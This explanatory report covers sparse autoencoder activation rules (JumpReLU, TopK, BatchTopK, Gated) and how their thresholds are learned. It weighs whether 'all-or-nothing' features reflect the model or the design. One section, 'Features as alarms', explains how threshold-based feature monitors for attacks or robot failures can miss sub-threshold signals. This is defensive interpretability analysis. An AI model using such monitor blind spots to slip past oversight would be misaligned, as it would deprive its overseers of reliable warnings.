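# Activation thresholds in sparse autoencoders and whether all-or-nothing features are real

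## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and in what sense can it be all-or-nothing?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few parts, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will mean something to a person, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. On any given word, nearly all features output exactly zero, and in several current designs a hard cut-off determines which ones do. A tiny change in the input can therefore switch a feature from clearly active to zero. It is not obvious whether this behaviour reflects something in the language model or only the way people build SAEs, and the answer affects anyone who relies on a feature to detect something.

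### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. Interpreting the entries of this vector, the neurons, one at a time mostly fails for language models. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 such neurons and found one that responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

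The alternative is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, which can involve many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) supports this view with the best-known example, which comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". If concepts are directions, the strength of a concept can be measured by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

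A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these extra directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap a little, the presence of one concept produces a non-zero reading for others that are absent, an effect called interference.

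Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five rarely occurring concepts in two dimensions, and it spread the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. When only one concept is present, at strength 1, the four absent concepts still get nonzero readings. The reading is cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of the two neighbouring directions and about −0.81 for each of the two further round.

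Real models have far more dimensions, and far more concepts active at once. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of random directions, where k concepts active together in d dimensions give an absent concept a stray reading of order √(k/d). With 2,000 dimensions and 80 active concepts, that is 0.2, against about 1 for a present concept. The readings of present concepts scatter by roughly the same 0.2. With 65,000 concepts in the dictionary, the largest stray reading is above 0.8 by the paper's formulas, and the weakest genuine one is near 0.55. So even if every concept is strictly present or absent, no single cut-off on these readings sorts them without error.

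Both ideas are still hypotheses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It lists many counterexamples and points out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise without superposition.

### What the SAE computes

Researchers use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE (also called a latent) and for the property of the text that the unit is supposed to track. A unit can fail to track that property, so this report calls the property a "concept".

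An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number per feature:

z = Wx + b

Row i of the matrix W is the direction that feature i reads, and b shifts each result up or down. The number zᵢ is the feature's pre-activation. An activation function σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero,

f = σ(z)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the survivors:

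x̂ = Df + c

Column i of D is the direction feature i adds to the copy, and c is a fixed offset. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and the copy, ‖x − x̂‖².

A feature is active on a token when its output fᵢ is above zero. The number of active features is called L0, which people usually report as an average over many tokens. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the smallest of their three Qwen3 language models, with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features and target L0 values of 80 and 160. At the sparsest setting, 65,000 features with a target L0 of 80, about one feature in 800 is active on a typical token.

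Training has to keep both the reconstruction error and the number of active features low, so the loss adds a sparsity penalty, weighted by a coefficient λ, to the reconstruction error. The natural choice is the L0 penalty, which adds λ for each active feature. But training works by following the slope of the loss, and the L0 penalty provides no slope because the number of active features doesn't change when the weights move slightly. Early SAEs instead used the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. This penalty has a slope, but it also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single feature whose true strength is 1, with λ = 1. If the SAE outputs a strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest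 at f = 1/2, half the true strength. The L0 penalty is the same for every non-zero strength, so under it the best non-zero value of f is exactly 1.

The same paper notes that the encoder both detects whether a feature is active and estimates how strongly, a distinction that matters for cut-offs. The original SAEs did both with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU removes the pentagon's −0.81 readings but lets the 0.31 readings through. Lowering b would remove those too, but it would also subtract the same amount from every genuine reading.

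*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU to separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. JumpReLU gives each feature its own positive threshold θ. Pre-activations above θ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. TopK and BatchTopK designs instead keep only the largest pre-activations. All of these designs discard some positive pre-activations, the sub-threshold values, and much of the dispute is about whether those values are noise or signal.

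### Three meanings of "discrete"

If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1, two tokens with pre-activations of 0.99 and 1.01 produce outputs of 0 and 1.01. ReLU would output 0.99 and 1.01. JumpReLU therefore turns an input difference of 0.02 into an output difference of 1.01, and no input can produce an output between 0 and 1. The height of this jump equals the threshold, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, and the thresholds of the public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B model seem to rise from earlier layers to later ones.

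The data have a gap if, over many tokens, few pre-activations fall near the threshold, with an "off" group well below it and an "on" group well above. The jump in the activation function does not create this gap. If the threshold is 1 and a feature's pre-activations on 1,000 tokens are spread evenly between 0 and 2, about ten will lie between 0.99 and 1.01, and the threshold divides a continuum. If instead 950 are close to 0.1 and 50 are close to 1.9, the function and its jump are the same, but the threshold could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 without changing which tokens activate the feature.

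The strongest claim is on-or-off use by the model, meaning that later layers treat the concept as either present or absent. Researchers attach the SAE to an already trained model to inspect it, and the later layers still receive the original vector x, including the part below the threshold. The vectors behind the readings of 0.99 and 1.01 may be almost identical. Unless the model has its own threshold at that point, it will respond to them almost identically, whatever the SAE outputs.

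There are theoretical reasons to think a model might have all-or-nothing features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents designs for networks that carry out true-or-false logic on concepts in superposition. The deep versions need "error correction" layers to stop interference from building up. These designs show how a network could use all-or-nothing features, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models do.

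Whether a feature's readings have a gap also does not establish whether later layers use the feature in an on-or-off way. A passage either is or is not in Arabic script, so the readings of an Arabic-script feature could well form two groups even if later layers respond in proportion to the reading. The random-direction calculation above began with concepts that were strictly present or absent and still produced overlapping readings, so the lack of a clean gap would not refute on-or-off use.

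People do conflate on-off activation with discrete features. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits JumpReLU with "near-binary on-off feature behavior" and says that this brings SAEs closer to the ideal of discrete semantic features. But the on-off behavior comes from the activation function, which would produce it even if its inputs were evenly spread. "Near-binary" also overstates the behavior, since the output varies freely above the threshold and could be 1.01 or 5. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes the ideal more strictly, as a quantity equal to 1 on samples where the concept is present and 0 on the rest, and contrasts it with concepts that vary continuously.

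### What would count as evidence

The jump follows from the definition of the activation function, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Looking for a gap requires measuring pre-activations before the cut-off is applied, because a histogram of the outputs is empty between zero and θ by construction. For a TopK design, the corresponding measurement is the distance between the smallest pre-activation kept and the largest one dropped. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) reports this distance for a small model.

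It also matters what weak activations mean. Bricken and colleagues used a plain ReLU, which kept them, so their Arabic-script feature shows what a threshold would remove. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. Most of the weak activations are therefore false positives, yet those tokens are about 190 times richer in Arabic than the text as a whole. A threshold above them would remove many false positives and some correct detections. This is one feature in a one-layer model, chosen because it was easy to analyse. But weak activations can be much harder to interpret than strong ones elsewhere too. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) starts from the observation that many SAE features are interpretable only at high activation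 strengths.

A test like the Arabic one requires an independent way to know whether the concept was present. Bricken and colleagues could use the character set. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data and scores each SAE unit's activity against the true answer, which is known for every sample. For a concept such as deception in a real model, someone has to label the samples, and the labels may be wrong.

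Testing whether the model itself uses a concept in an all-or-nothing way requires interventions. Researchers can move the activation vector gradually along the concept's direction and measure how later layers respond. A response that grows steadily suggests graded use, while one that stays flat, changes suddenly and then goes flat again suggests a switch. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern when moving from one prompt's activation to another's. The output barely changed until a boundary, where it changed sharply. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) also reports flat stretches, which ended sooner along candidate concept directions than along mixtures of two. But a boundary between two whole prompts is weak evidence of a switch for one concept, and even if the model has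 such a switch, it may not be at the SAE's threshold.

### Features as alarms

Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring as one use of a good decomposition, where a system watches one feature and reacts when it becomes active. Such detectors often record only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that take images as well as text. It selects features associated with attacks, counts how many have an output above zero, averages the count over tokens, and flags the image if the average exceeds a level that only a small fraction of clean images (for example, 2%) reach. The failure monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reduces each feature to a 0-or-1 bit per time step. Its alarm is based on how often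 the bit has been on over three windows of different lengths, and how often it has flipped.

If a feature has a threshold of 1, both schemes receive a zero whether its pre-activation is 0.99 or −5. Ten attack-related features with the same threshold and pre-activations of 0.9 give a count of zero. If a pre-activation alternates between 0.99 and 1.01, the robot monitor records the feature as switching on and off at every step.

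A feature used as an alarm outputs zero whenever its pre-activation is below the threshold θ. If there is a real gap in the data around θ, the user misses very little, because hardly any readings fall near the threshold. If the readings form a continuum, the alarm misses warnings that would be visible in the pre-activations, and how many it misses depends on where training happened to set θ. If the model also uses the concept in proportion to its strength, a reading just below θ still influences the model's behavior while the alarm shows zero.

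## How do JumpReLU, TopK and related designs decide that a feature is active?

The designs with hard cut-offs all decide whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength. JumpReLU compares the feature's pre-activation with a threshold specific to that feature, TopK compares it with the pre-activations of the other features on the same token, and BatchTopK compares it with a cut-off shared by the whole dictionary. A feature with the same pre-activation can therefore be active in one SAE and inactive in another.

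### Why one number is not enough

The Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses a toy example to explain why ReLU's single bias cannot both detect a feature and estimate its strength well. In the example, a concept is present half the time. When it is absent, interference from other concepts produces readings along its direction that follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the readings centre on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU feature turns a reading a into m(a − t) if a is above t, and into zero otherwise, where t is the threshold and m is a scale factor.

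With t = 0 and m = 1, the output strengths are correct, but the feature is also active on half of the text that lacks the concept, because those readings are above zero. Raising t to 1 cuts the false positive rate to about 16%, but a reading of 2 then produces an output of 1. Doubling m corrects the average but distorts the other outputs, so readings of 1.5 and 2.5 produce 1 and 3.

A jump solves this by separating the threshold t from the origin d. The feature outputs m(a − d) when a is above t. With t = 1, d = 0 and m = 1, a reading of 2 produces an output of 2, the false positives stay at 16%, and only about 2% of the genuine cases fall below the threshold. The authors offer this example for intuition and warn that it "could be totally off". It also assumes a concept is either present or absent, so it illustrates why a jump would help in that case but is not evidence that real concepts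 are like that.

ReLU SAEs also suffer from shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. The same paper measured it with a ratio γ, which is below 1 when an SAE's reconstructions are systematically too small. At layer 20 of Google's Gemma 7B, a ReLU SAE with about 10 active features per token had a γ of 0.77, and a Gated SAE with the same number had 1.00. Another experiment froze the directions of a ReLU SAE for a one-layer model and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the Gated SAE's advantage in reconstruction remained. So most of the benefit came from learning better directions, and the choice of activation function affects which features an SAE learns as well as how it computes their activations.

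The jump has a simple mathematical origin. *AbsTopK*, a 2025 paper on SAE activation functions, shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are each the exact solution to a small optimisation problem. For a single pre-activation z, the problem is to choose the output f that minimises ½(z − f)² plus a sparsity penalty.

- If the penalty is λf, the best output is z − λ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The cut-off and the shrinkage are the same number, and ReLU is the limit as λ goes to zero.
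- If the penalty is a flat λ for any non-zero output, keeping z costs λ and dropping it costs z²/2. The best output is z, unchanged, when z exceeds √(2λ), and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.5 the cut-off is 1.

A flat charge per active feature therefore produces a jump for any distribution of pre-activations, including a perfectly smooth one.

### The rules in full

**ReLU** keeps every positive pre-activation.

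**Gated SAEs** run two calculations on each feature. One decides whether the feature is active and the other estimates its strength:

gate = w·x + b_gate

strength = ρ(w·x) + b_mag

The output is the strength (or zero, if the strength is negative) when the gate is positive, and zero when it is not. Both calculations read the same direction w, and only the scale ρ and the biases differ. This sharing makes the Gated encoder a JumpReLU encoder in disguise. The gate is positive when w·x > −b_gate. Multiplying by ρ and adding b_mag to both sides turns this into

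strength > b_mag − ρ·b_gate

The right-hand side is a constant, the threshold θ. For example, θ = 1 when ρ = 1, b_mag = 0 and b_gate = −1. A trained Gated SAE therefore behaves like a JumpReLU SAE, although the two learn their thresholds through different losses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried giving the gate and magnitude calculations separate directions, which would break this equivalence, and the results were slightly worse.

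**JumpReLU** learns each feature's threshold θᵢ directly, along with the weights. The thresholds are fixed after training, so whether a feature is active depends only on its own pre-activation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) highlights that the number of active features can vary from token to token without any threshold depending on other features in the example or batch.

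**TopK** ranks all the pre-activations on a token, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so it has no stored threshold. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the rule from earlier work on autoencoders and used it to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They needed no sparsity penalty because k fixes L0 directly, and removing the L1 penalty removes the cause of shrinkage. To check this, they held the set of active features fixed and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These strengths were higher on average than the encoder's estimates in ReLU SAEs, but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs.

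The effective cut-off in a TopK SAE lies between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations, so it changes from token to token. A feature may need a pre-activation of 3 to be active on a token where many features have high pre-activations, but only 0.2 on a token where few do.

**BatchTopK** lets the number of active features vary from token to token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) pool the pre-activations of all n tokens in a training batch and keep the n × k largest. With their batches of 4,096 tokens and k = 32, they keep 131,072 per batch. In the SAE whose counts they plotted, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. The start-of-text marker, which carries little information, was among the tokens with very few active features.

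A BatchTopK SAE ranks activations across a batch during training, so whether a feature is active on one text depends on which other texts are in the batch. To avoid this dependence when the SAE is used, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking after training with a single global threshold. They take the smallest positive value kept in each of a number of batches and average these minimums. Every feature then uses this average as its θ in an ordinary JumpReLU.

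### One token under each rule

Suppose five features, A to E, have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on some token. We use the same pre-activations for every design to isolate the effect of the activation rule, although in practice SAEs of different designs would learn different weights and so produce different pre-activations. Let the JumpReLU thresholds for A to E be 1.0, 1.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.2, and let k be 3 for TopK.

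For BatchTopK, suppose each batch has two tokens and the six largest readings across both are kept. In one batch, the other token has low readings of 1.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. In another, it has higher readings of 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.7. The smallest reading kept is 0.6 in the first batch and 1.3 in the second, and the global threshold is their average, 0.95.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
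| ReLU | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ReLU with every bias lowered by 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, or Gated with shared directions | 3.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| BatchTopK in training, quiet neighbour | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| BatchTopK in training, busy neighbour | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BatchTopK in use, threshold 0.95 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

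Feature C has a pre-activation of 0.9 under every rule. It is active under JumpReLU because its own threshold is 0.7, and under TopK because only two features have larger pre-activations. Under BatchTopK, whether it is active during training depends on an unrelated token, and it is inactive at inference. JumpReLU is also the only rule here that can keep E, at 0.3, while dropping B, at 1.4, because all the others keep larger pre-activations before smaller ones on the same token.

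This difference matters when features have different natural scales. If E's interference never exceeds 0.1, a reading of 0.3 is good evidence for its concept, while 1.4 may be ordinary noise for B, so no single threshold suits both. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a study of what happens when L0 is set badly, found that one BatchTopK cut-off can be too high for some features and too low for others. Across SAEs trained at different levels of L0, the BatchTopK threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower cut-off lets more features through. The JumpReLU thresholds rose and became more varied, with the rise perhaps offsetting encoder biases that were also rising. The paper takes the growing variety as support for the idea that per-feature thresholds can settle near the right point for each feature.

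### Switching off because a rival rose

Under TopK, a feature can go from active to zero without any change in its own reading. In the example, C is the lowest-ranked feature that TopK keeps, at 0.9, and D is the highest-ranked one it zeroes, at 0.8. If a small change to the text raises D's reading to 0.95 and changes no other reading, C's output falls from 0.9 to 0 and D's rises from 0 to 0.95. Under JumpReLU, C would remain active at 0.9, and D would remain off because 0.95 is below its threshold of 1.0.

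A zero therefore means different things in the two designs. A JumpReLU feature is zero when its pre-activation is at or below a known threshold, whereas a TopK feature is zero when at least k other features have larger pre-activations. That can happen because the concept is absent, or because the concept is present but other features respond more strongly to the token. Someone using a TopK feature to monitor for a concept cannot tell these cases apart without looking at the pre-activations.

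How often such swaps happen depends on the margin between the last feature kept and the first one dropped, which was 0.1 in the example. Baker and Li tested how the designs respond to noise added to the pre-activations during training. TopK and BatchTopK fix the number of active features by construction, so the noise could only change which features were active. The JumpReLU SAEs had a target of 256 active features per token but ended up with 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

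Researchers can also swap one kind of rule for the other in a trained SAE. Gao and colleagues replaced the ranking in their TopK SAEs with one fixed threshold for all features. When the threshold let through fewer features on average than the k used in training, reconstruction was as good as with TopK at the same average number of active features. When it let through more, the fixed threshold did worse. This gap nearly disappeared when they trained the SAE with two values of k at once.

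Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, repeated the switch to a fixed threshold on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs trained at 64 active features and a threshold that kept the average at 64. The TopK SAE's explained variance fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511, so the unexplained part grew by about 5%. The BatchTopK SAE's explained variance rose by 0.0013. In Elimadi (2026), *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, the error of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 was also slightly lower with a fixed threshold. Mean squared error averaged 1.1601 over three training runs, and was 1.1546 when a fixed threshold was applied to one of them.

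So the exchange reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly. But these tests measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activation vector, averaged over many tokens, and the features that change status are mostly those near the cut-off, which contribute least to the reconstruction. An SAE could swap many of these features and barely lose accuracy. None of the three comparisons counts how many features changed from active to inactive on individual tokens, which a user watching one feature would want to know.

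Changing k has a clearer effect on individual features. When Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs at k = 128 and then lowered k, a growing number of features became active on fewer than one token in 100,000. These features' encoder directions and pre-activations had not changed, but they no longer ranked high enough to be selected.

### Do strong features crowd out useful ones?

*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that ranking activations by size harms BatchTopK. It calls the problem an "activation lottery", in which rare features with very large activations displace features with moderate but more informative activations.

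This concern has some merit, but the effect is limited because a reading of 100 takes one place, just as a reading of 1.4 does. A single spike can therefore displace only one other feature, and crowding becomes serious only if many features spike together. In BatchTopK, those spikes can be on different tokens, as in the example with the busy neighbouring token.

Their remedy, Sampled-SAE, first scores every feature over the whole batch. It keeps a pool of the K × ℓ highest-scoring features, where K is the target number of active features per token, and runs BatchTopK only within that pool. At ℓ = 1, the minimum, the pool holds just K features for the entire batch, while at the largest ℓ it holds every feature and the method is plain BatchTopK. They tried several scores, including the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared readings) and a random choice as a baseline.

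The results on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M are mixed. To test how well each SAE isolates known concepts, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a few selected features. With the L2-norm score and ℓ = 5, Sampled-SAE was more accurate than BatchTopK in two of four comparisons (0.743 against 0.676, and 0.851 against 0.802), about equal in another and less accurate in the last (0.856 against 0.876). It also reduced absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one covers the case. But unexplained variance rose from 2.5% to 4.7%, features from separate training runs were less similar to each other, and automatic interpretability scores were slightly lower.

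The gains do not show that the lottery was the problem, because the L2 norm, the score that did best, favors the spikes it was meant to exclude. The paper says that this norm rewards consistency, ranking a feature with readings of 10 on half the tokens above one with readings of 100 on 5% of them. But over 100 tokens, the steady feature scores √(50 × 10²), about 71, and the spiky one scores √(5 × 100²), about 224. Removing spikes is therefore probably not what improved the classifiers.

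The authors also tested the idea on artificial data, with concepts that were either rare or frequent and either strong or weak. BatchTopK, the design that supposedly crowds out informative features, explained about 99% of the variance. The Sampled-SAEs did much worse, and the authors were still looking for the cause when they published. They had not yet measured which of the four kinds of concept each SAE recovered, so the crowding-out is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

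### How the designs compared, and what came next

Each design's original paper reported a comparison in which the design came first or close to it. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ReLU SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. Gao and colleagues found TopK better than ReLU and at least comparable to Gated. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features each, and found that JumpReLU beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. Bussmann and colleagues then reported that BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better than JumpReLU at all three settings, but at two of them, replacing the original activations with BatchTopK's reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions more than replacing them with JumpReLU's.

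These rankings are less informative than they look. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the Gated and TopK comparisons differed in how they matched dictionary sizes, measured quality and handled features that never activate. Bussmann and colleagues had a related difficulty with JumpReLU, because they could get close to a target L0 only by trying different values of the sparsity coefficient.

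The designs differed even less in interpretability. In the JumpReLU paper, five people rated 405 features without knowing which design each came from, and they gave the three designs similar ratings. Gao and colleagues found an advantage over ReLU in an automatic test that describes each feature by the word patterns that activate it. For TopK features, these descriptions matched over 1.5 times as many of the real activations, with slightly more false matches. This fits the original purpose of a cut-off, since short descriptions can't easily cover weak and scattered activations.

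By 2026, the leading activation functions performed roughly equally well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) chose JumpReLU and BatchTopK for its tests because they had the best results among popular variants on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. *SynthSAEBench* describes the two as nearly equivalent. On its artificial data, with 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, the best features came from a Matryoshka SAE, which keeps the BatchTopK rule but trains nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own. It found the best features despite relatively poor reconstruction, the main measure earlier papers had used to compare designs.

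Other parts of the training recipe can matter more than the cut-off. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed individual features and measured the damage to the model's output. In SAEs of the same size on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, removing JumpReLU features did somewhat more damage than removing TopK features, whereas the paper's comparison across different models had found the opposite. Two JumpReLU SAEs trained on the same layer with different recipes had median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on a logarithmic scale.

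TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU share a drawback. Without the L1 penalty, they don't penalize the total strength of the active features. In many language models, a few enormous values make most of the variation in the activation vectors lie along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct a component of size 10 along this direction with one aligned feature at strength 10, or with two features that each point 60 degrees away, on opposite sides. Each of the two also needs a strength of 10, and their sideways parts cancel. The L1 penalty is 10 for the first solution and 20 for the second, whereas TopK penalizes neither, provided that both fit within k.

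Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs spread the dominant direction over many features, which differ between training runs. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from several random starting points and took the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most. Only 6.4% of these had a close match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised this to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction of everything outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

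In their wider comparison on GPT-2, the share was 17.5% for BatchTopK and 11.5% for a version of JumpReLU, against 100% for ReLU with an L1 penalty. Gated SAEs, which apply the L1 penalty to the gate rather than the output strengths, reached only 11% on GPT-2 but more than 85% on three other models. The problem was much milder in the two Gemma 2 models, where one direction dominates less. The features responsible make up only about 1% of the dictionary, but a researcher who ranks features by importance would look at them first. Whether the SAE has a unit for such a feature, and so anything to cross a threshold, can depend on its random initialization.

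## What determines where a learned threshold ends up?

In a TopK SAE, k determines the cut-off, but a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold θ for each feature. Training moves each threshold towards the point where keeping the feature reduces the reconstruction error by λ, the amount the loss adds for each active feature. That point depends on λ and on how reliably weak pre-activations indicate that the feature is present. When few pre-activations fall near the threshold, its starting value and other training details also affect where it ends up.

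### How training finds a slope for the threshold

On a single token, the loss has no slope with respect to the threshold θ. If a feature's pre-activation is 1.3 and its threshold is 1, raising the threshold to 1.01 leaves the output at 1.3 and the loss unchanged. The output stays at 1.3 until the threshold reaches that value, then drops straight to zero.

The average loss over many tokens does have a slope. If 1,000 pre-activations lie evenly between 0 and 2, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.1 switches the feature off on about 50 tokens, and raising it to 1.2 switches it off on about 100. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, derived this slope exactly. For one feature it is

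slope = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) × p(θ)

The last factor, p(θ), is the density of the feature's pre-activations at the threshold, which is high if many tokens have pre-activations close to θ. I is the amount by which the feature reduces reconstruction error on a token, and E[I | z = θ] is its average over tokens whose pre-activation z equals θ. Switching the feature off on those tokens raises the error by this average but removes a penalty of λ from each. If the average is larger than λ, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold, and if it is smaller, training raises the threshold.

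The saving is

I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

where d is the direction the feature writes, with length 1, and x − x̂ is the part of the activation vector that the reconstruction misses. The dot product measures how much of the missing part lies along d. The factor 2θ converts this into a change in squared error, since the feature's output at the threshold is θ.

Because x̂ jumps at the threshold, the paper counts the feature as half active there, which gives the right answer. Suppose the best strength along d is a. The squared error along d is a² without the feature and (a − θ)² with it, so the feature reduces the error by 2θa − θ². A half-active feature leaves a − θ/2 missing, and multiplying this by 2θ gives the same reduction.

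Training only has a batch of N tokens at a time, so it estimates the slope as

(1/Nε) × Σ (I − λ) K((z − θ)/ε)

The sum runs over the tokens in the batch. In the paper's main experiments, K equals 1 if z is within ε/2 of θ and 0 otherwise, so only tokens in a window of width ε, called the bandwidth, contribute. Dividing the number of these tokens by Nε gives an estimate of the density.

In practice, programmers compute this estimate with a straight-through estimator, an old method for training through a jump. The SAE computes its outputs with the real jump, but the software substitutes an invented slope for the jump's when it works backwards to find slopes. The invented slope of the feature's output with respect to θ is −θ/ε inside the window and zero outside, as if the output fell from θ to 0 along a ramp of width ε. The L0 penalty gets a similar ramp of height 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues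 proved that ordinary training with these two ramps produces exactly the estimate above.

For example, suppose θ = 0.1, λ = 0.04, and the encoder reads strengths correctly. On a token just below the threshold, the feature is off and its whole strength is missing, so I = 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. Just above the threshold, nothing is missing, so I = 0. With equal numbers of both tokens, the average saving is 0.01. This is well below λ, so training raises the threshold.

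In this method, only the thresholds receive a gradient from the L0 penalty. The encoder and decoder train only on reconstruction error, so λ affects them only by changing which features are active. He and colleagues describe the same L0 penalty and bandwidth for their 2026 SAEs, so the method is still in use.

### The resting point

A threshold stops moving when the average saving at the threshold equals λ. Putting the expression for the saving into the slope formula gives

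2θ E[a | z = θ] − θ² = λ

This simplified calculation is not from the paper. It assumes that the rest of the SAE is fixed and that *a* is the strength that gives the best reconstruction, given what the other features contribute.

Without noise or overlap, the reading equals the true strength, so a = θ for readings at the threshold. The equation becomes θ² = λ, or θ = √λ. With λ = 0.04, the threshold settles at 0.2. *AbsTopK* gives the standard result for L0 penalties, which is √(2λ) when the loss contains half the squared error. The JumpReLU loss contains the full squared error, which has the same effect as halving λ, so the standard result also becomes √λ.

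With noise, part of a typical reading near the threshold is spurious. If c is the share that is real on average, then E[a | z = θ] = cθ, and the threshold settles at √(λ / (2c − 1)). For example, c is 0.8 if all of a feature's readings are inflated by a quarter, or if 20% of them are pure interference. The same equations cover a feature whose concept another feature has already partly reconstructed.

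| Real share of a reading near the threshold (c) | Resting point for λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 or less | none; the threshold keeps rising |

Without noise, every feature would have the same threshold, and a single global cut-off like BatchTopK's would work just as well. Differences between learned thresholds must therefore come from differences in noise and overlap, or from unfinished training. A threshold also cannot settle where most readings are interference, however small λ is. A rare concept has fewer genuine readings relative to stray ones, so c is lower at any given reading and the threshold tends to be higher.

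The earlier toy example, with readings centred on 2 when the concept is present and on 0 when it is absent, shows how much noise can matter. If we treat the first kind of reading as correct and the second as worthless, genuine readings outnumber stray ones only above 1.17. Raising λ from 0.04 to 0.4 then moves the threshold from about 1.18 to about 1.28. Without the stray readings, the same change would move it from 0.20 to 0.63.

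The data can determine a threshold almost completely, even when there is no gap in the readings. The threshold settles a little above the point where genuine readings start to outnumber stray ones, which need not be where readings are scarce. In this example, readings are sparsest near 0.8 and about as dense at 1.18 as they are at 0.

The formula also has no term for how often a feature is active. A feature can be active on a large share of tokens as long as its weakest activations each reduce reconstruction error by at least λ. This may partly explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more features active on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated ones. These features tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000.

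### A continuum and a gap

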